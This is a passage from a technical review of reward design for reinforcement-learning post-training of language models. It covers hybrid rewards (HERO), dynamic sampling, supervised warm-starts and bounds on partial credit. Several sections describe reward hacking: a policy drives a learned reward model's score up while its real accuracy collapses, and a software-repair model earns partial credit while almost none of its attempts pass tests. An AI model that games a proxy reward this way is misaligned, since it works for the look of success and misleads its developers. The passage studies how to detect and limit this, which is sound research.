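| OctoThinker-8B, easy to verify | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to verify | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
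| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO has the highest average in every comparison, although it loses on a few individual tests. Qwen's reward-model-only baseline may be unreliable, because its score on each of the four easy-to-verify tests is the same for the hard-to-verify training set as for the mixed one, which is probably a copying error.

Confining the scores worked better than adding the two rewards together. When Tao and colleagues trained Qwen on easy-to-verify problems with a weighted sum of the rewards, the best of three weights gave 58.7 on the easy-to-verify tests and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the hard-to-verify tests. HERO gave 62.0 and 73.2, or 60.8 and 69.4 without the prompt weighting. Varying only the scores of rejected answers gave 61.4 and 68.4, so most of the benefit came from partial credit for failures. A reward model ten times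 larger made little difference.

Training on the reward model alone could also fail completely. In one run, the average score it gave on hard-to-verify problems rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while the trained model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

These experiments provide less evidence about tasks where almost nothing passes. Tao and colleagues sorted the training problems by whether a generated solution passed the verifier, so the easy-to-verify set contained only problems that some model had already solved. HERO's largest gain for Qwen came from training on that set. When trained on problems whose generated solutions had failed, HERO beat the reward model alone by 1.7 points on the easy-to-verify tests and 2.8 points on the others.

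The narrow range also gives less protection when every answer in a group fails. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the four rejected answers above get advantages of −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26 whether α is 0.05 or 0.5, and the reward model's scores alone determine the update for that group.

### The practical case for continuous rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, recommends continuous rewards wherever a program can measure quality. Verma argues that as training proceeds, pass-or-fail rewards produce a gradient only on prompts of intermediate difficulty, because every answer to the easy prompts passes and every answer to the hardest ones still fails. A continuous reward keeps the hard prompts useful because it can give different scores to answers that are wrong by different amounts.

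Verma also says that a smooth correctness factor keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward.

The runs behind this advice give mixed support:

- In an early run, the model could not do the task at all. The reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.
- A vision model learned to draw a box around a described object, with the overlap between its box and the true one as the reward. Overlap rose from 0.321 to a peak of 0.881 in 44 steps. Verma reports no pass-or-fail run for comparison, so this shows that the reward worked, not that it worked better.
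- A model that counted objects in images went from about 78% to 100% accuracy in 127 steps with a reward for the exact count. Since it often succeeded from the start, it did not need partial credit.
- A search agent had the reward described earlier, which added points for good behaviour to points for correctness. Its training score held at about 0.50 while its rate of exact matches fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

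Partial credit can push a model toward the rewarded intermediate steps instead of the solution, and the clearest example comes from software repair. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 real bugs, at first rewarding it only when the tests passed. Within 30 steps its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens. Later versions added partial credit for actions such as running commands and producing a code change, and several measures to stabilise training. Rewards now varied within groups of attempts, and the last run stayed stable for 146 steps, but the average reward stayed near 0.18 and only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

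### Remedies that leave the reward alone

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples. *Dynamic sampling* does this by discarding groups in which every answer gets the same reward and drawing new ones until the batch is full. The table shows how the amount of sampling needed grows for groups of eight answers.

| Pass rate | Groups with no success | Answers drawn per group with a success |
|---|---|---|
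| 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 1% | 92% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 1,004 |
| 0.003% | 99.97% | about 32,000 |

Dynamic sampling is practical when 1% of samples pass, but usually hopeless when only 0.003% do. It also replaces hard prompts with easier ones unless the program keeps sampling from the same prompt.

A low pass rate is not always a reason to change the reward. In one run, Verma trained a 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 1.2% to 5.0% after 10 steps and 29.7% after 20. In another run, about 70% of steps had no successes, and Verma almost stopped the run before noticing that the model was learning from the others.

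Easier prompts can provide the early successes. Suppose a second prompt in the threshold example shares the parameter θ but passes when x ≥ −3. At θ = −4, it passes 16% of the time. Once training on it raises θ to −1, the original prompt also passes 16% of the time. This depends on both prompts needing the same skill. In response to the run with 156 steps of zero reward, Verma recommends starting with easier tasks, but the book has no controlled comparison of this remedy.

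The evidence is strongest for improving the starting model. Razin and colleagues found that a short period of supervised fine-tuning increased the reward on the datasets with vanishing gradients, while a higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied outputs did not. On a question-answering dataset, supervised fine-tuning with labelled answers for 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual training steps was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward that it reached after full supervised training. The models were small by current standards, but demonstrations should also help larger models because they supply correct answers that a model would almost never find by chance.

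Demonstrations may not exist for the hardest tasks. After the software-repair runs, Verma proposed having a stronger teacher model guide the student token by token on the student's own attempts. The teacher must be able to do the task, and Verma tested the method only on school mathematics, where the student was already nearly as good as the teacher.

### When partial credit is worth the risk

Partial credit makes most sense when most groups still contain no success, even with a better starting model and easier prompts. It has to measure progress toward passing. Overlap with the correct box does this well, because the model can increase it only by drawing a better box. Verma advises rewarding verified results, such as a form field containing the right value, rather than actions, such as clicking on the field.

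Giving partial credit only when the final answer is correct stops a model from earning it on failed attempts. But if every attempt fails, the model gets no partial credit and training stalls again. Verma therefore rewards valid format and verified progress even on failed attempts, and gives bonuses for things like efficiency only to attempts that succeed or make verified progress.

The size of the credit limits the possible damage. Suppose a passing output earns 1 and a failing one earns between 0 and c. If J is the pass probability, the average score is between J and J + c(1 − J). Let J* be the highest pass probability the model could reach. The model with the highest average score must score at least J*, so its own pass probability is at least

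(J* − c)/(1 − c)

With c = 0.05 and J* = 90%, this limit is 89.5%, so the credit can lower the pass rate by only about half a percentage point. With c = 0.5, the limit is 80%. But if the best reachable pass rate is only 5%, the limit is zero even with c = 0.05, and the highest-scoring model may never pass. Small credits are therefore safest on tasks that the model can eventually learn to pass often. The limit also assumes that training does not divide by each group's standard deviation, because doing so would enlarge small credits whenever a whole group fails.

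Partial credit is most useful early in training. The learned rewards that beat the true reward did so only at first, and rewarding the fraction of tests passed sped up early learning in code generation but did not raise peak performance. A developer can track the real pass rate separately and remove the partial credit once most groups contain both passes and failures. If the partial score keeps rising while the pass rate stays flat, as in the software-repair runs, the partial credit is rewarding the wrong thing.
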